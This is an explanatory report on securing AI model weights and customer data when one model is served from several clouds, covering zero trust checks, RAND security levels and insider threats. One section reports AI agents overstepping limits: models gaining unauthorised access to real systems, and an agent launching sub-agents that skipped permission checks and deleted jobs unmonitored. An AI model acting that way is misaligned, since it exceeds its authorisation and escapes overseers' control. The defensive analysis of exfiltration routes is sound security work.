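# Access control and security architecture for AI models served from several clouds

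## How one AI model is served from several clouds

Once trained, a large AI model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies these files can run the model without the developer. Inference means running the trained model on an input to produce an output. For the largest models, inference takes racks of specialised chips, more than most developers own, so developers rent them. The weights of a commercial model, and the prompts and documents that customers send to it, are therefore often on machines owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft or another cloud provider.

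Access control determines which people and programs may reach those weights and that data. Businesses have long used it to guard payroll, email and source code, and much of current practice is called zero trust. A zero trust system does not grant access based on network location, so a machine inside the company network is trusted no more than one outside it. Instead, the system checks the identity and context of each request. The US standards agency NIST has published the best-known design for these checks. How much of this applies to model serving depends on where the weights and prompts go and who runs the machines along the way.

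### Three parties and two ways of hosting

Inference in a rented data centre usually involves three parties. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, lists them with their interests. The model owner holds the rights to the weights and decides where they may run. This is normally the developer, though a company that has trained a base model further on its own data may own the result. The data owner supplies the input and receives the output. The cloud provider owns and operates the machines. The model owner wants to keep the weights from both other parties, and the data owner wants the same for prompts and answers. The provider wants to host the work and still be able to assure both that it cannot look. (When Google serves its own Gemini models, the model owner and the provider are one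 company, and a good part of the problem goes away.)

These wishes are hard to meet because inference multiplies inputs by weights, and the chips need the real values of both. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. The weights and the prompt are therefore both unencrypted at some point on the provider's machines. A trusted execution environment, an area of hardware whose memory the host's operator and operating system cannot read, can limit where they are exposed, but they still have to be decrypted inside it.

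The developer can rent virtual machines, accelerators (chips, such as GPUs, that do most of the arithmetic), private networks, storage and key management from a cloud provider and build its own service on them. The developer's engineers write the gateway, manage the customer accounts and keep the service's logs. The provider still runs the control plane, the administrative interfaces that create, configure and delete machines, keys and permissions. Anyone with enough privileges there can copy or reconfigure what the developer has built.

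Under the other arrangement, the cloud provider runs the service itself, and customers call the model through the provider's own interface. Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI services work this way. Customers sign in with their existing cloud accounts, and the model's developer doesn't have to handle the request. Google, for example, began offering OpenAI models to selected customers in October 2026. Google says the models run on dedicated Google infrastructure, every query passes through an isolated gateway, prompts and outputs stay within a set data boundary, and the service connects to Google's audit logs and identity management (Mynavi News, *Google Cloud、OpenAIモデルを提供開始*, 2026). It also promises not to train models on business customers' data (Pogorelec, *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI*, 2026). Google made these commitments at launch, and nobody outside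 the company has yet published a test of them.

A customer cannot always tell from the invoice which arrangement it has bought. An Anthropic-run Claude service billed through Google Cloud became generally available in October 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026). Digital Matters is a small trade site, so its report deserves some caution. If the report is right, a company can now buy Claude from Google under either arrangement, and the choice determines who employs the people who could in principle read its prompts.

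### Why several clouds, and which ones

A shortage of computing capacity is probably the simplest reason to serve one model from several clouds. Anthropic wrote in its October 2026 IPO prospectus that it had operated in conditions where "customer demand exceeds available compute". The prospectus, quoted at length in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, describes a fleet that mixes Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic has also said that this mix lets it match each workload to the chip that suits it best.

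Many customers also want to use models on the cloud that already holds their data. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*, reports that Matt Garman, who heads Amazon Web Services (AWS), said customers had long wanted to run OpenAI's models where their applications and data already were. Buying through the cloud provider also lets them pay with money they have already committed to it. Anthropic took 47% of its 2025 revenue through Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to a prospectus figure that Hindustan Times' *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud's Model Garden* repeats from Reuters.

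In April 2026 Anthropic called AWS its primary training and cloud provider, said it was using over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, and committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. It also trains and runs Claude on Google's TPUs. Under an agreement with Microsoft and Nvidia, Anthropic made Claude available in Microsoft Foundry, Azure's model service, and committed to up to one gigawatt of Nvidia systems. Anthropic's prospectus adds another provider, SpaceXAI, which Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029; Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the passage. These sources don't give each cloud's share of customer traffic, and Anthropic gives no breakdown by chip.

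OpenAI reached the same position later and quickly. Microsoft held the exclusive right to sell its models until April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*, 2026). OpenAI has since announced general availability on Amazon Bedrock, in both AWS's commercial regions and its GovCloud regions for government work. In June, OpenAI (2026) let Oracle's customers spend their cloud credits on its models, but this payment arrangement does not by itself show that Oracle's machines answer the requests. On 21 October, OpenAI announced that its models would come to Google Cloud's Model Garden, starting with a private preview, with general availability to follow within weeks. A month later, OpenAI's head of partner sales still described the Google business as just starting (Haranas, *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy*, 2026). Microsoft remains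 the primary cloud partner, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Google just made an unexpected AI deal*.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic, according to the prospectus as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic therefore has to consider whether a cloud provider would profit from a copy of Claude, a question that seldom arises for a business renting servers to run its payroll.

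### The path of a request

In this example, a developer stores a model in cloud A and serves it from clouds A, B and C. The model has one trillion parameters (individual weights) of one byte each, so it occupies 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). This size is realistic, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of mid-2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters.

A customer's program sends a prompt over an encrypted connection to a gateway, which checks the caller's credentials, looks up which models the account may use and limits volume. *Securing AI at Enterprise Scale* (Messenger and Kularathna, 2026) describes Google's version for Kubernetes, the widely used system for running software in containers. Its gateway enforces limits per user and monitors for patterns of abuse, while a separate filter, Model Armor, inspects every prompt and response for attacks, personal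 data and harmful content. Such a filter has to read the text, so the encryption of the customer's connection must end at or before the filter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which the customer encrypts the prompt so that only a trusted execution environment can decrypt it. The provider's gateway then receives the prompt as ciphertext, so any content filter has to run inside that environment.

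The gateway passes the request to a router, which forwards it to a group of machines that has the model loaded and capacity to spare. If the developer runs the service, its router may be able to use all three clouds, so accelerators in cloud C may process a prompt that entered through cloud A. If a cloud provider runs the service, the router belongs to that provider, and the request normally stays in its cloud.

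The inference server on the chosen machines splits the text into tokens, the short pieces of text that the model works with, and batches the request with requests from other tenants (customers who share the same machines). The accelerators then do the work in two phases, as the survey *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) explains. During prefill, they process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, and arithmetic is the bottleneck. During decoding, they produce the answer one token at a time, and each step has to read the model's parameters from memory again.

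Customers share accelerators because of how the second phase reads the model's weights. If the 1 TB model uses all of its parameters at each step, the accelerators read 1 TB to produce one token for one customer. With 100 customers in the batch, the same read produces 100 tokens, or 10 gigabytes (GB) of weight traffic per token. Giving each customer separate accelerators would be safer, but each 1 TB read would then produce only one token instead of 100.

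To avoid repeating calculations, the server keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in the key-value cache. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text and the batch size, and Noor and colleagues put it at tens of gigabytes per session for long documents and conversations. This makes sharing a server matter more, because the cache holds a customer's material in processed form, in memory that other customers' requests also use. The survey lists leakage of prompts between tenants among the hazards.

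The answer goes back the same way. The inference server turns tokens into text and streams the text to the gateway, where the filter may inspect it too. The gateway counts tokens for billing, writes its log entries and sends the text to the customer over the encrypted connection. Depending on the settings, the logs may include the full prompt and answer. If they do, a second copy of the customer's data remains after the session ends.

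### The path of the weights

The weights travel less often than prompts, and in much larger pieces. When training ends, they are usually unencrypted in storage that the developer controls, because few developers train inside a trusted execution environment. The developer encrypts the files and places them in cloud A's object storage, a service that stores large files for programs to fetch. It also places a copy in each of clouds B and C, for three stored copies in total, so that machines there do not have to download 1 TB over the internet each time they start.

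By default, cloud storage services usually encrypt files as they arrive and decrypt them for any program that has permission to read them. This protects a model's weights if someone steals a disk, but not if someone obtains a valid read permission. If the developer encrypts the files before uploading them, a program needs both the permission and the key to read the weights.

Before serving the model, a machine fetches the files over the cloud's internal network. Messenger and Kularathna describe how this works on Google's Kubernetes service. The inference program fetches the files using a workload identity, a verifiable name for the running program, so the machine doesn't need to hold a long-lived key. The files go into the host's ordinary memory, where the host normally decrypts them if they are still encrypted. The host then sends them to accelerator memory over the PCIe bus, which links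 the processor and the accelerators.

The weights stay unencrypted in accelerator memory for as long as the server runs, because every decoding step reads them. The 1 TB model is too large for one accelerator. If each accelerator could give 100 GB to weights, one replica would need at least ten, each holding a tenth of the model. If the developer needs 50 such replicas in each of three clouds to handle its traffic, there are 150 complete unencrypted copies of the model in memory, spread over 1,500 accelerators, compared with three encrypted copies in storage. The number in storage depends on the developer's choices. The number in memory rises and falls with demand, and in a provider-run service the provider's software may start and stop the replicas.

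Starting a new machine is slow because it must first load the model's weights. Transferring 1 TB over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes 80 seconds, which is within the range of tens of seconds to minutes that Noor and colleagues give for cold starts of large models. Operators therefore have good reason to leave machines loaded when traffic is low, or to cache the weights on local disks. Both practices keep a copy of the weights within reach of whoever controls the host for longer.

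### What changes from one cloud to the next

The steps are much the same on every cloud, but each provider has built its own controls around them. The table lists only each provider's main services.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-run model service | Bedrock | Vertex AI, Model Garden | Foundry |
| Identity system | AWS IAM | Cloud IAM | Microsoft Entra ID |
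| Key management service | AWS KMS | Cloud KMS | Azure Key Vault |
| Record of administrative actions | CloudTrail | Cloud Audit Logs | Azure Activity Log |
| Accelerators, among others | Trainium, Nvidia GPUs | TPUs, Nvidia GPUs | Nvidia GPUs |

The first problem is that cloud A does not recognize a program's identity from cloud C unless someone has set up federation, an arrangement by which one cloud accepts identities issued by another. Each provider also has its own language for permissions, so an engineer who has tested a rule in A has to rewrite it for B and C. Logs come in different formats too, so when an intruder moves from one cloud to another, someone has to combine two partial records to trace the intrusion.

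Accelerators differ in the protection they offer as well as in speed. According to Messenger and Kularathna, Google extends memory encryption and attestation (a hardware-signed statement of the code and configuration a machine is running) to TPUs and to certain machines with Nvidia GPUs. A developer that wants the same protection for all 150 replicas has to find an equivalent on every chip it rents, or accept that some replicas are less well protected.

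These differences all affect how the developer manages encryption keys. Suppose the developer has encrypted the weights and keeps the key in cloud A. A new server in cloud C has downloaded the 1 TB of encrypted weights but cannot start without the key. The developer can put a copy of the key in C's key management service, but the security of the weights then also depends on C's administrators and permission rules. Alternatively, the server in C can request the key from A, which then needs a way to verify which program on which machine is making the request.

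## Who might attack, and what they would take

How strictly cloud A should check a server in cloud C before releasing the key depends on who might be posing as that server and what they want. An attacker on a model service has four possible goals: to steal the weights, read customers' prompts and answers, tamper with the model, or use it without authorisation. A control that works well against one of these can be useless against another.

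### Four targets

The weights are probably worth the most to a thief. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and pays only to run the model, which RAND puts at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the weights. Once a thief has a working copy, the developer can't filter or log the requests sent to it, or recall it. The defender's main advantage is the size of the weights, since moving a terabyte takes time and shows up in traffic records.

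Prompts and answers are much smaller than model weights. A document of 10,000 words takes up about 60 kilobytes, so a 1 TB model is some 17 million times larger. A limit on outgoing traffic that would delay the theft of the weights by weeks would not noticeably delay the theft of the document. Customers' data also sits in places the weights never reach, such as the gateway, the content filter and the logs.

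An attack on integrity changes the model instead of copying it. The attacker alters the weights, or the program that serves them, so that the model answers some requests wrongly or passes data to an outsider. The attacker needs write access but doesn't have to move anything large out of the provider's network. Storing the model in several clouds can help the developer detect such an attack, because comparing digital fingerprints of the three stored copies shows if one has changed. The comparison would miss a change made only to the copy in one server's memory.

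Attackers can use a model without authorisation even if they have no access to its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential a program presents to use a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block biological misuse. Anthropic closed the route on the day it found out. The contractors took no weights and reached no customer data. Attackers can also use a model through stolen customer accounts, or gain some of its abilities by training a copy on its outputs.

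### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's framework addresses only theft of the weights. It leaves out integrity and the misuse of legitimate interfaces, so a developer that follows it fully has covered only one of the four targets.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 routes an attacker could use to get at model weights. RAND included a route if it found evidence of its successful use against a real system, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for cases that are not public. The experts then scored each route's feasibility from 1 to 5 for five groups of attackers, ordered from least to most capable. They assumed the victim had the defences of an average technology company.

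The scores are rough central estimates of expert opinion, not measurements. RAND reports that experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, and much more about ordinary hacking than about spying, bribery or break-ins. Eight of the routes are probably out of reach for the three weaker groups but open to states. RAND suspects that many companies have not thought about them.

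Each security level takes its definition from the group of attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs, encryption of weights where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, keys in a key management system, monitoring of copies |
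| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount over 100 a year | Trusted execution environments, hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

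Ordinary enterprise security makes up much of the lower levels. RAND ties each of the first four to a stage of the zero trust maturity model published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. SL4 already demands the highest stage, so protection beyond that relies on isolation, hardware and guards. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

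Anthropic places itself well below the top of this scale. Its Risk Report of February 2026 says its protections aim to stop most non-state attackers, but not state programmes that target the company specifically. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry once models can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. The policy does not commit Anthropic to following that recommendation unilaterally.

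### What each added cloud multiplies

RAND sorts its 38 routes into nine categories. The last column below is an inference for the developer that serves its model from clouds A, B and C, because the framework is not specific to serving from several clouds.

| RAND's category | Routes | What clouds B and C add |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | New host software to attack; the developer's own serving software has the same flaws everywhere |
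| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Another set of administrator accounts in each cloud |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Another identity system in each cloud, with its own bugs |
| Bypassing the security system | 3 | More stored copies and more settings to get wrong |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Little, if the model and its serving software are the same |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | New links to tap and new equipment to eavesdrop on |
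| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | New buildings, guards and technicians |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Each provider's suppliers; the developer's own code libraries do not change |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion | 5 | Each provider's staff; the developer's own staff do not change |

Administrator accounts are the clearest example of a risk that grows with each added cloud. If, to use invented numbers, an attacker has a 2% chance each year of reaching the weights through the administrators of any one cloud, and the clouds fail independently, then the yearly risk with three clouds is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If the third cloud's risk is 5% instead, the total rises to about 8.8%, and more than half of it comes from that cloud. Good security in the other two doesn't make up for the weaker one, because the attacker needs only one copy of the weights.

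According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to secure, partly because new computing capacity keeps arriving from providers whose security varies in maturity.

The number of staff with physical access grows in the same way, and the developer has less control over them. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be allowed to access the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, and others thought that unnecessary or impossible. A developer can reduce the number of its own staff with access, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft each decide how many technicians work in their buildings and who holds the highest privileges on their control planes.

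Using several clouds increases the number of some copies of the weights but not others. There are three encrypted copies in storage because there are three clouds, and any extra copies of the key exist for the same reason. The number of unencrypted copies in memory, 150, depends on demand, so using several clouds spreads them over more buildings and administrators without adding to them. RAND treats centralising all copies on a limited number of monitored systems as critical from SL2 upwards, because many other controls depend on it. A developer can still do this across three clouds, but it has to keep three sets of monitored systems to the same standard.

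The other routes do not depend on how many clouds serve the model. An attacker can still take over the laptop of an engineer who can reach the weights, or bribe that engineer. Running the inference server on more clouds does not add flaws to the software, but an attacker who finds one can use it on all of them. An attacker who copies the model by querying it needs only one working interface. The developer's own staff and systems therefore remain the first place to look for weaknesses, and nothing it buys from a cloud provider will make up for an engineer's carelessness with a laptop.

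### Leaks so far

By 2024 RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. The certain case is presumably Meta's LLaMA, which Meta had been giving to approved researchers when a copy of the weights appeared on a file-sharing network in March 2023. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed the other leak, which he blamed on an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required a break-in, because both developers had handed over the weights and relied on the recipients not to pass them on. That should concern anyone who ships weights to other companies' machines.

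As of late 2026, no frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole its weights, but this is limited evidence of safety. RAND notes that most intrusions by well-resourced groups go undiscovered for years, and its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. A thief who copies weights also leaves the original in place and can run the copy in private. The public record therefore can't show how often theft has been attempted or whether it has ever succeeded.

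### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. For its stronger models, the company promised a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which would leave the weights "highly protected" against most attackers. The attackers in scope included corporate espionage teams, but an amendment of 14 May 2025 excluded "sophisticated insiders".

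In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. He wrote that the policy covered corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Claude's weights sat in many of those companies' ordinary data centres. He argued that a senior executive at one of them could give such a team physical access to a machine and have the access logs adjusted, and that a competent team with unlimited physical access could then extract the weights. Habryka thought this unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at around 6%. He objected because the policy, as written, promised protection against it.

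Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment without exception. In a brief later answer, he cited the May amendment on sophisticated insiders as the response to Habryka's concern.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, at first gave the same answer. He took "insider" to cover people with authorised access at partner companies as well as Anthropic's employees, which he thought matched CISA's usage. He later narrowed this, saying that by sophisticated insiders he meant people with authorised access to the weights. He considered provider staff who could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation to be attackers in scope. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he had not followed every detail of how the company vetted its partners.

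Habryka thought this concession revived the original charge. Most data-centre managers and executives presumably have no authorised access to Claude's weights, so on Karnofsky's reading the policy did promise protection against them. The remaining disagreement was technical, about whether they could extract the weights. Another participant cited AWS's Nitro System, which gives Amazon staff no mechanism for reading customers' data, and a review by the security firm NCC Group that found no gaps in that claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such designs. He also read Anthropic's paper on confidential inference as a list of protections that current data centres lack.

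The wording supports Anthropic better than Habryka allowed. Anthropic's February report defines sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights". Read literally, that includes a technician at a cloud provider. But Anthropic's stated reason for excluding sophisticated insiders suggests a narrower meaning. The changelog of its current policy says that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft does not significantly change the risk. That reasoning fits one company's trusted engineers much better than the operations staff of three of the world's largest companies. Habryka's reading of the exclusion's purpose therefore seems more natural, even if the definition is loose enough to support Anthropic's.

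Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version, but version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, lacks it. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the detailed lists of controls, and the new text contains nothing specific about cloud staff. The February Risk Report includes corporate espionage in its scope but excludes sophisticated insiders, so the same ambiguity remains there.

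RAND's SL3 covers disgruntled employees and other insiders, so Anthropic's ASL-3 is narrower on this point, whatever "insider" means. The ten controls that Anthropic lists for weight security also focus mostly on access by its own employees. They include a second employee's approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, a ban on unapproved software on employees' devices, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. These defend well against a stolen login or a rogue engineer at Anthropic, but a cloud provider's technician with physical access to the servers does not go through any of them. The controls that act inside the cloud, such as restrictions on where weights may be stored, depend at least partly on the provider for enforcement.

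### AI agents on the inside

RAND's 2024 list has no entry for an AI agent that already works inside the developer's systems, often with permissions much like an employee's. Anthropic now plans to monitor insiders for worrying behaviour and counts AI systems among them. Incidents in 2026 explain why. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for testing, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside partner's test environment had wrongly left them connected to the internet. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another incident, on Anthropic's own cluster. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on machines with very sensitive resources, and old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks. One of them deleted a large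 number of jobs. No monitoring covered these agents, so staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar says Anthropic has not fully answered several questions, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach. That is the right question for access control, because an agent with excessive permissions can do the same damage by accident or on purpose, and its permissions therefore need the same limits and records as a person's.

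### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, is the most direct US law on the subject. It requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law lets developers decide how strong the protection should be, and its reporting clause for stolen weights applies only if the theft leads to death or injury. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the company meets SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance document.

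The EU's AI Act goes a little further on paper, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, which for most developers means a cloud provider's data centres. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them was due to begin a year later. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way for developers to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers they aim to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, keep track of copies of the weights, and encrypt them in storage and in transit. They must also report a serious breach, such as a theft of weights, within days, even if nobody was hurt. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a sample company framework that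 draws mainly on this chapter.

SB 53 and the AI Act both rely on documents that developers write for themselves, because the companies' voluntary policies came first and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, served as a foundation for both laws. Neither law requires a particular RAND security level. SB 53 avoids the dispute over the word "insider" because it covers transfer by "internal or external parties", which includes a cloud technician either way. The developer still decides how well to protect the weights against that technician.

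## Enterprise zero trust: repeated checks and withdrawal of access

Since the law leaves the level of protection to developers, most will probably start with the zero trust checks that large companies already use. NIST published its design for these checks in 2020 as SP 800-207. In older corporate networks, anyone who logged in could reach many systems, and so could an intruder with one stolen login. NIST's design instead assumes that an intruder is already on the network. This suits a developer that rents machines in clouds A, B and C, because it does not own the networks there.

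### Decision points and enforcement points

A request for a resource, such as a file of weights, first reaches a policy enforcement point, the component that lets requests through or blocks them. The enforcement point passes the request to a policy decision point, which NIST divides into a policy engine and a policy administrator. The engine makes the decision and logs it. If the engine approves the request, the administrator issues a credential for the session and signals the enforcement point to open the connection. If the engine later withdraws its approval, the administrator signals the enforcement point to close the connection.

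Suppose a new inference server in cloud C tries to read the encrypted weights from storage. The engine's rules might allow the server to read the weights but not change or delete them. NIST's design also lets the engine use the server's software version, the time, the server's past behaviour and reports of current attacks in its decision. The engine could therefore refuse a server that has the right name but an outdated operating system.

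NIST calls the area behind an enforcement point the implicit trust zone. It compares this zone to an airport boarding area, where everyone has passed the same checkpoint and is trusted from then on. The zone should be as small as possible, because the enforcement point can't control what happens inside it. An ordinary business can keep the zone small by putting a separate gateway in front of each database. In model serving, the zone can hardly be smaller than one running copy of the model. In the example, that copy spreads over ten accelerators, holds 1 TB of unencrypted weights and may serve 100 customers at once.

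### One set of rules for three clouds

The gateway, filter, router and inference server are separate programs that call each other over a network. Chandramouli and Butcher (2023), in *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications*, adapt NIST's design to services of this kind that run in several clouds. Their document, SP 800-207A, relies on a service mesh, a layer of software that handles the connections between programs. (Butcher works for Tetrate, a company that sells such software.)

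The programs run in clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. Each cluster has its own mesh with a local control plane, which distributes the rules to the enforcement points in that cluster. A global control plane defines one set of rules for the whole company and sends it to every local control plane. A single control plane for all three clouds would be simpler, but one failure could then stop the service everywhere.

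The enforcement points are proxies, small programs that intercept traffic on its way to and from other programs. Chandramouli and Butcher describe three kinds:

- Ingress proxies check requests that enter a cluster from outside.
- Sidecar proxies run beside each program and check calls between programs in the same cluster.
- Egress proxies check requests that leave the cluster.

The mesh's rules refer to programs by name instead of by network address. A rule might allow the router to call the inference server's text-generation function and nothing else. The same rule works in A, B and C, so the developer doesn't have to rewrite it for each cloud, and it still applies if the router moves to another machine. The clouds' own services, such as storage and key management, still use their own permission systems, so the developer has to write those permissions three times.

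Companies often do not know which of their programs need to call each other. Chandramouli and Butcher suggest recording the calls programs make now and writing rules from that record. This should be easier for a model service than for a bank with hundreds of old applications, because an inference server has few legitimate callers. But if an intruder is already making calls during the recording, the new rules may allow those calls.

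The proxies must meet three conditions, which come from the idea of a security kernel, the small part of a system that enforces its security rules. No request may bypass the proxies, someone must be able to verify that they work, and they must be independent of the application's code, so that a bug in the inference server does not switch off the proxy beside it.

The requirement that nothing bypass the proxies is hard to meet in model serving. The fast links between accelerators usually carry data that no proxy inspects. A cloud technician who reads a server's memory sends no request that a proxy could block. The proxies in cloud C also run on that cloud's machines, so whoever controls the machines may be able to change the proxies. Zero trust removes the need to trust the provider's network, but the developer still has to trust the provider's hosts unless special hardware protects the memory.

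A global control plane also gives attackers a new target. An administrator who can change its rules can open access in all three clouds at once, by mistake or on purpose. NIST therefore wants every configuration change logged and open to audit. An attacker may also try to cut the control plane off from the network. If a local control plane then keeps applying its last set of rules, the service in cloud C stays up, but a withdrawal of access made in cloud A doesn't reach it. The developer has to decide in advance how long a cluster may run on old rules.

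### One request, five checks

SP 800-207A lists five checks for every request, labelled ID-SEG-REC-1 to ID-SEG-REC-5. In the example, a customer's program sends a prompt to the gateway in cloud A, and the router forwards it to an inference server in cloud C.

ID-SEG-REC-1 requires encryption between every pair of programs, wherever they run. The prompt is therefore encrypted from the gateway to the filter, from the filter to the router, and from the router to the server in C. Someone tapping the line between the clouds learns little beyond the timing and size of the messages.

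ID-SEG-REC-2 requires the programs to authenticate each other. The router presents a short-lived certificate that proves its workload identity, and the inference server presents one in return. An impostor cannot authenticate with a stolen network address alone, but this protection depends on how programs get their certificates.

ID-SEG-REC-3 covers what one program may do to another. Once the server's proxy has identified the caller as the router, it checks what the router is allowed to do. The router may submit a prompt, but a call to load different weights or copy the server's memory to a file should fail. Chandramouli and Butcher give an example rule that limits one service to a single type of request on a single path. If the proxy's own rules are too simple for a decision, it can call an external authorisation service.

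ID-SEG-REC-4 requires authentication of the end user. Without it, the server in C could identify only the router as the caller, and the router calls on behalf of every customer. Because Chandramouli and Butcher consider it impractical to authenticate the user again at every step, the gateway checks the customer's credential once and exchanges it for a signed token that names the customer. Each program along the way can then check the signature itself. They assume that a user's action starts every request, and call for multifactor login that resists phishing. But the customer of a model service is often a program with an API key, and a program can't approve a login on a phone.

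ID-SEG-REC-5 concerns whether a customer may use a particular resource. In a model service, the resource could be the model itself, a version trained on one customer's data, or a document that a customer uploaded. The software that reads the customer's token must verify its signature as well as decode its contents. Software that only decodes the token would accept a forged one, so anyone could claim to be any customer.

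After these checks, the inference server batches the prompt with other customers' prompts. A bug at this stage could send one customer's answer to another even if all five checks worked as designed. The checks also don't detect whether a permitted customer is using the model to build a weapon or collecting its answers to train a copy. The model service needs other controls for these problems.

### What "continuous" means in practice

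Zero trust is often described as checking continuously. The US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) calls for continuous authentication and authorisation of every person, device and application. NIST, by contrast, calls for access to be granted per session, and accepts that the evaluation behind it may have taken place only "sometime recently".

Chandramouli and Butcher say that services should ideally authenticate each other for every request, but that this would slow applications down too much, so they accept authentication once per connection. The two services exchange certificates when they open a connection, but not for later calls on it. To limit the risk, the connection must be short. It usually lasts as long as the certificate remains valid, or as little as 15 to 30 minutes, depending on the settings.

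The objection about speed is weaker for inference than for most business software. Loading one web page can trigger dozens of internal calls that each take a few milliseconds, so a new certificate exchange for each call would noticeably slow the page. A long answer from a large model takes many seconds, so an extra exchange between router and server would add little delay. A developer could therefore authenticate much more often on this link than the document requires.

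Permission checks can also be more frequent than identity checks. A proxy that has already authenticated the caller can apply the current rules to each new request, so a rule change takes effect before the connection ends. This doesn't stop a large download already in progress, because the download is a single request however long it takes.

### How long a thief can keep going

When someone steals a program's credential, the thief's access does not end at the moment the developer notices. In the worst case, the exposure window is a simple sum:

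exposure window = time to detect + remaining credential life + remaining connection life

The terms add up because a thief can open a new connection just before the credential expires, and that connection can then run for its full permitted time. If the developer can cancel the credential immediately, the second term falls to almost zero. If the enforcement point also closes open connections, as NIST's design allows, the third term does too.

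Suppose the thief can send data out at 10 gigabits per second, or 1.25 GB per second. A 30-minute connection can carry 2.25 TB, more than twice the size of the 1 TB example model. Sending the whole model takes 13 minutes and 20 seconds, so even a 15-minute connection is long enough. The table gives the window for several invented cases.

| Case | Time to detect | Credential life left | Connection life left | Window | Data at 10 Gbit/s |
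|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant detection and cancellation, but open connections continue | 0 | 0 | 30 min | 30 min | 2.25 TB |
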